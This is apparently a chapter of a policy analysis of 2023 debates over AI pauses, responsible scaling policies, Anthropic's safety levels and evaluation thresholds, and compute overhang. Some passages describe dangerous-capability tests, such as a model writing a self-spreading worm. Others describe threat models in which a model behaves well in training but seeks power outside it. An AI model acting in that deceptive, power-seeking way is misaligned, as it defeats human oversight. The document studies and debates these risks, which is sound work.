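ARC Evals explained in a footnote that it made the edit because some readers feared it would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could pause globally and reliably. The group did not say outright that a reliable global pause would be better. It said its staff had differing views on pausing.

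### If other companies race ahead

RSPs could increase the danger if careful companies slowed down and careless ones took the lead. ARC Evals therefore suggested that a developer could leave itself room to continue past its own limits in some situations, on these conditions:

- It believes that other developers' scaling poses an unacceptably high risk.
- It has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation.
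- It tells its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its own scaling is no longer safe.
- It keeps working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

Using the exception would embarrass a company, because it would have to announce that its product might cause an immediate catastrophe. But the company alone decides when the conditions are met.

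Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment. He argued that every company believes it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French company Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also did not expect the duty to inform the authorities to deter anyone, because a government so inactive that a company feels it must race to protect the public will probably not stop the company either.

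The exception has a reasonable purpose, because a company that stopped alone could hand the lead to whichever rival cares least about safety. But it also gives up much of the trust between rivals that the pause letter's supporters hoped a first agreement would build. If every policy contains the exception, each company can point to the others as its reason to continue.

### Anthropic's first policy

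Anthropic was the first company to adopt an RSP. It published the policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals described the general idea, and thanked the group for its advice. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASL), loosely copied from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

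- **ASL-1:** models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program
- **ASL-2:** models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker, or no more useful than a search engine. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 here.
- **ASL-3:** models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can do some simpler parts of what a model would need to survive and copy itself
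- **ASL-4 and above:** not yet defined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

Each level requires stronger protections, and Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its announcement, it said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because solving them was the only way to keep scaling.

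Anthropic would test a model every three months, and whenever its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra computation, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 units, so the test should trigger at 1. In the worst case, the company tests the model just below 1 unit, finds nothing, and does not test again until just below 4. The second test triggers late, but effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. The factor of six is the weak point, because nobody had built a dangerous model from which to measure it.

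To test for autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm that used a language model to spread to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic set the pass rate for each task this low because it thought a model with a 10 per cent success rate could easily be improved.

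The bar is low, but ten tries are not many. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

chance of passing a task. If the tries and tasks are independent, its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77 per cent, so the test would miss it nearly a quarter of the time. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and planned to improve them.

If the alarm went off before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. There were three main outcomes:

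- **The test was too cautious:** Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before it continued.
- **The model was close to the next level:** training would stay on hold until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- **The model had already passed the next level:** Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether to delete them.

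A company that wants to resume training has an obvious temptation to call the alarm false, since it makes that decision itself. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Christiano thought this was much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight.

Anthropic's exception for emergencies was narrower than the one ARC Evals had suggested. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. It would first consult governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary rival would not justify loosening the rules. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable,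 a position it abandoned in later versions of the policy.

### How much risk a good policy could remove

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. He thought realistic safety requirements would then probably lead developers to manage the danger or pause.

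He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further, and in an ideal world he would have paused immediately. But he expected such a pause to have significant downsides and be hard to achieve, and he did not want it to be the only option. He thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan to detect and respond to greater danger. He also conceded that cutting the risk tenfold might still leave a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling this "responsible".

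A tenfold cut is a lot to ask of both the tests and the response to them. Suppose that tests catch a share *d* of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and that the response prevents catastrophe in a share *r* of those. The fraction of the risk that remains is

1 − *dr*,

so a tenfold cut requires *dr* to be 0.9. Even if the tests catch 95 per cent of the dangerous cases, the response must work in about 95 per cent of them too.

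One commenter found the tenfold figure "wild", mainly because they had doubts about the response. They thought that much depended on how hard alignment turned out to be, and that even nearly perfect tests would lead to a pause of only a few years. They expected a strong international treaty to reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 60 per cent to about 50.

Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation as well as promises by companies, and that very good RSPs would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He expected far more effort to go into the problem at that point, perhaps a thousand times the low end, because an industry worth trillions of dollars would have stopped for years over safety. If researchers still failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a world that understood the danger well could hold off for many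 years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation.

Someone else pointed out that safety rules in other fields may have had very large effects, citing a rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. The sceptic partly conceded the point and raised their estimate of the reduction in risk from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. That was still far below a factor of ten, which would cut a 60 per cent risk to 6 per cent, while a factor of 1.25 would cut it only to 48 per cent.

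Part of the gap arises because the two were imagining different policies. Christiano's figure assumes a very good policy that governments enforce on everyone, so it is not a forecast for Anthropic's policy. He claimed only that Anthropic's policy meaningfully reduced the risk, and he said his main worry was that developers would not adopt good RSPs or carry them out properly.

### Supporters who wanted more

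Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had helped ARC Evals with the wording of its proposal, also wrote that autumn that he would have the world pause now if it were up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 per cent if companies developed advanced AI soon and much as they were doing. His pause would cover general improvements in AI ability, the chips most useful for large training runs, and research into better algorithms. Developers could take a small step forward once it was clear how to do so with negligible risk, and would then have to stop again. He thought the process might take decades.

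He supported RSPs because he did not expect enough people to agree to this. Some thought the idea of danger was absurd, some expected companies to solve the problems in time, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. All of them might accept that certain test results would justify a pause. Once they did, they could still argue about adding other conditions.

Karnofsky was less sure about a partial pause. He tentatively thought a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without enforcement abroad. He was also tentatively against a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

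Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a good reason to treat his support for RSPs with caution, since RSPs let both companies continue. It counts in his favour that he preferred a global pause, which would have stopped them, although he risked little by endorsing a pause he thought unlikely. He was at least open about this preference when some opponents were accusing RSP supporters of hiding theirs.

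Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and previously worked at MIRI, was more critical of the campaign for a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he welcomed the campaign but complained that it had no concrete proposal. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably knows what should end it, and can ask companies and governments to put that condition into an RSP. He thought that wanting a pause without such a condition meant wanting a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now.

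Hubinger described one way for RSPs to succeed:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models show certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets.
2. Governments turn these promises into law.
3. At first, companies show that their models are safe by showing that they are unable to do serious harm.
4. Before models become able to seize power, researchers learn to understand their inner workings well enough to tell whether they would try.
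5. The law then stops any company that cannot demonstrate this understanding.

He thought companies would find it easier to give up a possible future model than one they could build and sell now. He also believed that early political victories bring more influence, so a modest first rule would make a stricter one easier to pass.

Nobody knew how to do the fourth step. Hubinger acknowledged this but replied that every plan for a good outcome relied on solving some open problem. If the law was already in force, failure at the fourth step would at least stop companies from scaling, but if governments had not yet acted, only the companies' own promises would restrain them.

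Several commenters disputed that a pause was vague. One was "very much willing to defend" FLI's request for a pause of at least six months. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it would last. The commenter agreed that the conditions for ending it might look a lot like RSPs, but wanted companies to stop until they had internationally acceptable policies. Hubinger would have been very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. The commenter shared that intuition but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. They now disagreed mainly about whether companies should keep scaling while the rules were being written.

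Another commenter thought the best option would be an international halt to chip production, algorithmic progress and scaling, lasting perhaps 20 years. In the commenter's view, good RSPs would be worse than that but probably much better than a single lab pausing. This ranking seems fairer than Hubinger's title, since RSPs compare well only with the weaker kinds of pause.

### Risk without numbers

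Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. Companies there usually begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. They then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and make changes until the risk is low enough. While the project runs, they monitor the risk and report it to the people affected. Campos complained that RSPs skip the beginning of this process and set limits on what a model can do without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is below those limits.

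For example, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had been careless or unlucky. He raised the same problem with the bioweapons limit, asking whether it is acceptable for a tenth of people with a life sciences degree to match a specialist if it is too dangerous for most of them to do so.

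Campos pointed out that American regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. He knew that nobody could calculate this figure for a language model, but engineers had begun estimating the risks of reactors in the 1970s, when they understood them poorly, and had improved with practice. In his view, a company has failed a safety test if it does not understand its product well enough to show that the risk is acceptable, and its ignorance is no reason to lower the standard.

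He had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported that several answers were above 1 per cent and that the highest was 5 per cent. An informal poll of people he knew is weak evidence about the risk, but it shows that some informed people would not have called Anthropic's limits responsible.

Campos did not want to throw everything away. He praised the tests and the detailed protections, and suggested several changes:

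- Companies should call the policies "voluntary safety commitments", because "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue.
- They should state that the policies are not enough and name the measures that would be.
- They should promise to adopt those measures if every other large developer does.
- An independent panel should estimate, for example, how likely China, Russia or North Korea is to steal an ASL-3 model in a given year.

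A defender of RSPs found the critique frustrating. The defender agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and thought the important question was whether these policies would make stronger laws easier to pass. The defender expected they would, because AI's growing economic importance would give governments many chances to revise the rules. Campos doubted there was enough time. He asked for an example of an industry that had greatly improved a weak safety framework within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes.

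Neither of them could prove a prediction about politics, but the reply does not answer the complaint about missing probabilities. Anthropic could have addressed that complaint without waiting for any government.

### Who has to prove what

In a comment on Hubinger's post, a defender of the pause letter objected to the assumption that any pause would be temporary. FLI's pause was to last until there was a positive demonstration of safety, and the commenter thought this might be impossible for the next generation of models. A company that decides for itself when to resume still faces the competitive pressure that made it race. The commenter wanted developers to show outside organisations that scaling was safe before they went ahead.

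Under both approaches, a company stops if tests reveal a danger it cannot contain and continues if it can prove that a model is safe. When nobody can tell whether a model is safe, an RSP allows the company to continue, while FLI's rule requires it to wait. This uncertainty was normal in 2023, since Anthropic itself wrote that positive evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible yet. FLI's rule would therefore have meant a halt of unknown length, much as Zvi had complained in March.

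The strongest argument for FLI's rule is that tests only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. A commenter on Christiano's post compared relying on them to training a model on its exam questions, because solving every known problem is little evidence that the unknown ones are solved. Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but replied that nobody can shift the burden of proof just by declaring that it has shifted. He argued that governments and companies would need persuading, and that a published policy would give critics something specific to attack. He would have voted for a lower limit than Anthropic's, or for stricter protections on any system larger than LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The commenter feared that a specific policy would make everyone overconfident, and that regulators who copied it would respond only to dangers for which they already had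 evidence.

Making the developer prove safety first also poses a practical problem. Another participant in the debate pointed out that researchers might need to study a more powerful model to learn how to make it safe, but the rule would forbid them to build it.

Supporters of RSPs did accept that the burden of proof would eventually have to shift to developers. Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 included an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large catastrophe, and Hubinger wanted governments to require a similar demonstration. FLI wanted this proof before anyone trained a model more powerful than GPT-4. Anthropic would require it only at ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, so in 2023 nobody outside the company could work out how powerful a model would have to be to trigger the requirement.

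## Whether a pause would lower the risk or raise it

The people who argued over responsible scaling mostly assumed that stopping would make AI safer, and disagreed about when to stop. Other researchers who feared advanced AI thought a pause could make a catastrophe more likely, because it might leave alignment researchers without the models they needed to study, end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or let less careful developers take the lead.

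### The September 2023 debate

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about the question on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in September 2023. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts, the first of which appeared on 16 September. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate in October in *Pause For Thought*.

Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but Alexander found that they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban new models above some limit, such as GPT-4's training compute, and allow smaller ones, perhaps under a regulator. Governments would also track advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. Most participants also expected any pause to end eventually,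 because better chips and training methods would one day let people train powerful models on a laptop.

Alexander sorted the proposals into five kinds:

| Kind | What would happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months or so, then carry on | Little changes in six months |
| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody may recognise the moment |
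| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until a regulator is ready to review new frontier models | A deceptive AI might fool the regulator |
| Total stop | Companies stop for as long as governments can enforce it | Chips and training methods keep improving |
| No pause | Companies continue at their present speed | Alignment research may fall behind |

In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) defended regulatory pauses, as did Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) of MIRI wanted a long halt because people were "radically unprepared on a technical level" for smarter-than-human AI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) of EleutherAI, which develops open language models, opposed any pause. An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory argued for a pause that would start only when tests showed danger.

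Alexander read FLI's request as a call for a simple pause, which the organisers could not find anyone to defend. He concluded that the pause letter was a compromise that nobody really supported. That conclusion goes too far, since someone was still defending the letter under Hubinger's post a month later, but it fits the doubts that early signatories expressed in interviews.

Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, complained to Alexander that he had taken his distinction between a pause and a regulatory pause from her opponents. She and her fellow campaigners mostly wanted a long pause, to give researchers time to solve alignment or governments time to write effective rules, and to at least keep people alive if alignment proved impossible.

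### Manheim's complaint about a straw man

Manheim rejected an immediate, temporary pause because nobody could monitor or enforce it. He wanted an international agreement that would leave existing models in use and sort future ones into three groups: those developers could release freely, those they could release only with approval, and those they could not build at all. Every country would immediately pass a law that, starting in 2025, banned any model larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Bans on dangerous kinds of model would have no end date, but experts could relax each one once they agreed those models were safe.

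In the comments under Belrose's post, he accused her of attacking a straw man. She had criticised a temporary pause in some countries, while he was proposing national rules that would lead to international ones. She replied that he could not assume the international rules would follow. Without them, the countries that had acted would have only the partial pause she was criticising.

Her answer is fair, because calling a measure a stopgap does not guarantee that anything will replace it. But Manheim was right that many objections to a pause depend on the assumption that governments will lift every limit when it ends. Larsen, who wanted regulation too, also thought a six-month pause would do little more than delay scheduled training runs.

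Belrose also opposed a pause that every country joined, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent global tyranny. In the comments she put the chance of such tyranny at about 30 to 40 per cent if a ban succeeded, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. On those figures, a perfectly effective ban would do far more harm than good. Someone who accepted her estimate for tyranny but put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 60 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion.

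The estimate for tyranny is hard to assess because it depends on how governments enforce the ban. Manheim pointed out that a successful ban could mean anything from a world body with military powers to an ordinary treaty with inspections. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship because usually either countries do not sign global treaties or the treaties do not work.

Manheim came away from the debate less confident that countries would agree to a full moratorium. He was also convinced that the participants differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

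### Learning from stronger models

Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Engineers watch how it behaves, choose a correction and try again. She thought a pause would force alignment researchers to practise on GPT-4, which they could already align pretty well. She expected it to resemble the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general language model to experiment on and so worked on theory. MIRI later called its own efforts a failure, and Belrose thought the theories had misled the whole field.

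That comparison exaggerates the harm. Researchers before 2020 had nothing like GPT-4, but during a pause they could keep studying it. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. One forum commenter added that researchers trying to work out what happens inside language models were still studying ones no larger than GPT-2.

Belrose was optimistic about alignment because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do to a brain. During training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust each number so that the model does better. If the model were secretly planning murder, she argued, training would almost certainly weaken the plan, because the plan would not improve the model's answers.

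Critics replied that training does reward planning, and that a model good at planning might seek power because power would help it achieve almost any goal. It could behave well in training and act against people outside it, and researchers had no reliable way to tell such a model from a safe one. If the critics are right, GPT-4's good behaviour is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

Even if stronger models do help researchers, that is a better argument against pausing at GPT-4 than against pausing at all. Someone who thinks researchers learn most from advanced models could support letting companies build them and then halting for as long as possible.

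The argument for delaying a pause has become somewhat better since 2023. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and he hopes AI systems will do most of the work. A permanent halt at GPT-4 would have ruled out that help. AI's recent successes in mathematics make his hope more realistic. Carlsmith still wants the ability to slow down, because automated researchers need time too.

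Three years of work on stronger models did not settle whether alignment was going well. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), researchers sounded optimistic until a string of incidents that year, chiefly one known as the HuggingFace hack. This change of mood is weak evidence about the models, but it suggests that many researchers had not been very confident in their optimism.

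### The jump when a cap ends

A compute overhang is unused computing capacity that builds up while governments cap the size of training runs. It worried Belrose because she thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable. Yudkowsky wanted to stop AI development because people might get only one try at aligning such a system, while Belrose feared that stopping would cause that sudden jump.

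As an invented example of how the overhang grows, suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, and that companies would double their training budgets every year without a cap. The largest run they could afford would then grow by a factor of 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 each year. If a cap holds runs at the same size for *T* years, and companies then go straight to the size they would otherwise have reached, the largest run becomes 2.8 to the power *T* times as large in one step.

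| Length of the cap | Jump in compute | Jump from cheaper compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 7.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 years | about 170 times | 5.4 times |

The sudden jump is dangerous because it gives researchers and the public no time to learn from the models in between, even though it takes companies no further than they would have gone without a cap.

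Overhang is a weak objection to a six-month pause, because a jump of 1.7 times is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It is a much more serious objection to a five-year cap, though most of the jump in that case comes from assuming that budgets would keep doubling. Investors might not fund models that companies were forbidden to build.

Actual growth has been faster than the invented rate. By December 2025, the Microsoft data centre in Lee's estimate could do about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the time GPT-4's own run took, while the invented rate would give only about 17 for the period since GPT-4's release. But companies built such data centres because larger models kept attracting customers and investors, so they would probably have built far less under a cap.

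For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs looking for a technology whose progress stopped for outside reasons and then jumped back to its old trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II and only resumed in earnest in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend.

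Heninger suggested several reasons for this. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and students go elsewhere while it lasts. A ban on larger models would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly. A reader on AI Impacts objected that AI might be different, because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's search is a good reason not to expect a full rebound by default, but it cannot rule one out for a technology that depends so heavily on compute.

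Practical problems would also slow a rebound. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman noted that companies learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), although a company that knew when the cap would end could order them in advance. Companies may also have little spare compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a shift from spare compute to a shortage, and a company short of chips would have to divert them from serving customers to train a much larger model.

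### Better algorithms and a halt on chips

A cap on compute does not stop people from finding better training methods. MIRI's treaty drafters cited an estimate that these methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed under the cap for five years could match a run 3⁵ = 243 times larger that used the old methods. The jump when the cap ended would still be about 170-fold, but it would follow five years of gradual progress.

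In this example, better methods and extra compute together would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 each year without a cap, and by 3 with one. Because these gains multiply, the delay depends on the ratio of their logarithms:

log 8.4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.9.

A given advance would take about 1.9 times as long under the cap. *Is pausing AI possible* offers a similar guess, that a strictly enforced limit on compute would slow AI development by a factor of roughly two to four.

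The delay shrinks if algorithms improve faster. MIRI's technical governance team later suggested a factor of 60 a year, at which an advance would take only 1.25 times as long under the cap. A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers could not test their ideas at full scale, but they might save up untested ideas and make the final jump larger.

Stopping work on chips would reduce the jump. If factories kept making chips but the chips stopped improving, budgets that doubled every year for five years would allow a 32-fold jump (2⁵). If the factories stopped as well, companies could only compete for existing chips. A company that gathered four times as many chips as before could make a roughly fourfold jump, however long the cap had lasted.

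Karnofsky and Christiano both wanted an ideal global pause to cover some hardware, but FLI did not ask for this. Chip-making machines would be a practical place to start. As *AI breakout time* points out, a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one, though governments would still have to watch existing chips.

Governments could also raise the cap in steps and test new models at each step. Belrose replied that compute would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. If regulators took five years to bring companies back to the old trend after a five-year cap, they would have to let compute grow by a factor of about 7.8 (2.8²) a year. But they could instead allow growth at the old rate, a factor of 2.8 a year, and leave companies five years behind the old trend.

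### Where the work would go

Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to push AI development into other countries. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would work for companies in countries without a pause, and those countries' governments would spend more in the hope of overtaking everyone else.

Even an agreement between the United States and China might not solve this problem. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who asked whether the American government would have to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories abroad. He also asked whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers.

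Chip controls would partly address the concern that researchers would move abroad, because they could not train a frontier model there without the chips. But Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that any such policy may have a breakdown point, when training runs become too small for governments to detect.

A pause would also do harm if it mainly stopped careful developers. Alexander noted that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. Even a cap that everyone obeys would slow some laboratories more than others. According to *Slowing AI*, a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would let other laboratories catch up with the leaders, while more expensive compute would slow all of them about equally.

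Stein-Perlman told Alexander that he was less worried about Chinese values than about the number of leading laboratories, because more laboratories would find it harder to cooperate when AI became dangerous. He also feared that the United States would notice China catching up and end a pause early, which would let companies use the overhang.

How long one country can pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of the two-year lead that Alexander gave as an example in 2023. If MIRI's more recent estimate of about six months is right, an American pause of that length would use up the whole lead. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that even a joint pause would let China catch up unless the pause also covered chip production and research, since China is behind in both.

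Two countries that each fear being overtaken do not have to race. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your country can then reduce the risk by getting there first if the rival is rushing, but rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk if the rival has stopped. Each country may do best by copying the other, so assuming that a rival will cheat can start the race that both want to avoid. This reasoning holds only if both governments believe in the danger, because a leader who thinks superintelligence is safe will rush whatever the rival does.

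### A pause that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023), who had opposed the pause letter in March, worried that governments would stop AI for too long. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, introduced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. An AI pause could also become permanent, because nobody can prove that a new model is safe, and a growing overhang would make governments more afraid to lift the pause.

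Some moratoriums do end quickly, as Barnett acknowledged, including the halt on recombinant DNA research that FLI had taken as its model.

Barnett thought a long pause would need much harsher enforcement than a short one. People might eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their old level in about a decade. He doubted that governments could maintain a pause for more than a few decades without a global police state.

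The anonymous researcher replied that governments could ban further research on AI and chips, and that this seemed much easier than building a police state. MIRI later put such limits in its draft treaty. But Barnett had already argued that stopping research on algorithms would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. The researcher's plan would still require policing, though less than watching every computer in the world would.

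If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, waiting for it would also mean more deaths. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and found that they would generally gain from a delay of a few years at most. Roughly, another year of delay is worthwhile for them if it reduces the risk from AI by more than their risk of dying while they wait.

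About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. People alive today should therefore want to wait if a year of research reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but not if it reduced it by only half a point. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at around 0.1 per cent a year, so someone who cares mainly about future generations should wait even for a half-point reduction. He thinks several years of delay could easily be worthwhile, but is less sure about decades, because researchers will probably make the easiest discoveries first.

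Alexander was gloomier than Carlsmith about a future without AI. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50 per cent chance that, without AI, civilisation would be dead or in steep decline within a century because of threats such as engineered diseases. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 0.7 per cent a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure, although Alexander was counting decline as well as extinction. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds.

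### Waiting for signs of danger

The anonymous researcher wanted governments to require a pause once a model passed a danger threshold. For example, a company might have to stop when its model could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself, with 80 per cent reliability, and could continue only after showing it had dealt with the risk. This resembles an RSP that governments enforce.

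The researcher argued that alignment researchers would then have better models to study, and that people would have clearer evidence of danger, so they might agree to a longer pause. A fixed ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would be easier to explain and harder for companies to get around, but the researcher thought these advantages were minor. The researcher wrote that a permanent worldwide halt might be better than either but was not realistic.

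One forum commenter compared this plan to walking towards an abyss in thick mist and hoping to stop at the edge. Tests might miss the danger, and stopping would take time even if they caught it. Thousands of people may work at the leading laboratories, and governments would have to pass laws and negotiate agreements. Manheim noted that nuclear arms treaties between two countries could take three or four years to negotiate. If tests gave one year's warning and governments began negotiating only then, a treaty that took that long would come two or three years too late.

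This is a good reason to prepare for a pause early, but not necessarily to start one early. Governments could pass the laws and set up inspections while companies were still training models. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and prefers checks at every new level of ability to a single pause. Manheim told the anonymous researcher that he would accept a conditional version of his own ban, which he had proposed for 2025. He expected AI to show the remaining warning signs in less than two years, so he thought the researcher's conditional pause might begin before that ban.

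## Whether to ask for the ideal policy or the achievable one

Some researchers proposed halting AI development only once signs of danger appeared, because they did not expect the world to stop sooner. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano both promoted responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in the autumn of 2023, although both thought an ideal world would pause immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy also believed that a sane world would stop, but they made this their main public message. The four disagreed more about which policy to advocate than about what the world should do.

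### An accusation of lying

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, his colleague at Conjecture, published an essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had talked about pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and too many of these people had given them the same reasoning:

1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but this is not feasible.
2. It is therefore better to advocate something feasible.
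3. Anyone who asks for too much will lose credibility, and with it the chance of getting the feasible policy.
4. It is best to be tactical about what one says, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their intentions. They claimed that many safety researchers privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, and thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die if it did not. In public, the same researchers supported RSPs much more loudly.

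In the essay, Leahy and Alfour complained that this made it harder to campaign for a stop. They kept hearing that they were a minority even among people who worried about AI, and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They blamed Dario Amodei and ARC Evals for presenting RSPs in a way that made a moratorium look extreme.

Leahy and Alfour's best argument concerns the third step, which is partly circular. Researchers avoid calling for a stop because it sounds extreme, but it sounds extreme partly because so few researchers call for it. Leahy and Alfour wanted the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy to break the circle with a blunt press release. Safety staff at the laboratories would repeat the message, followed by the heads of the laboratories. Leahy and Alfour admitted that the first people to speak would lose some influence.

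### Second-best policies and private beliefs

The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum compared RSPs to a minimum wage. Somebody who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. This argument defends people who openly support a second-best policy, but Leahy and Alfour had in mind people who conceal what they would prefer.

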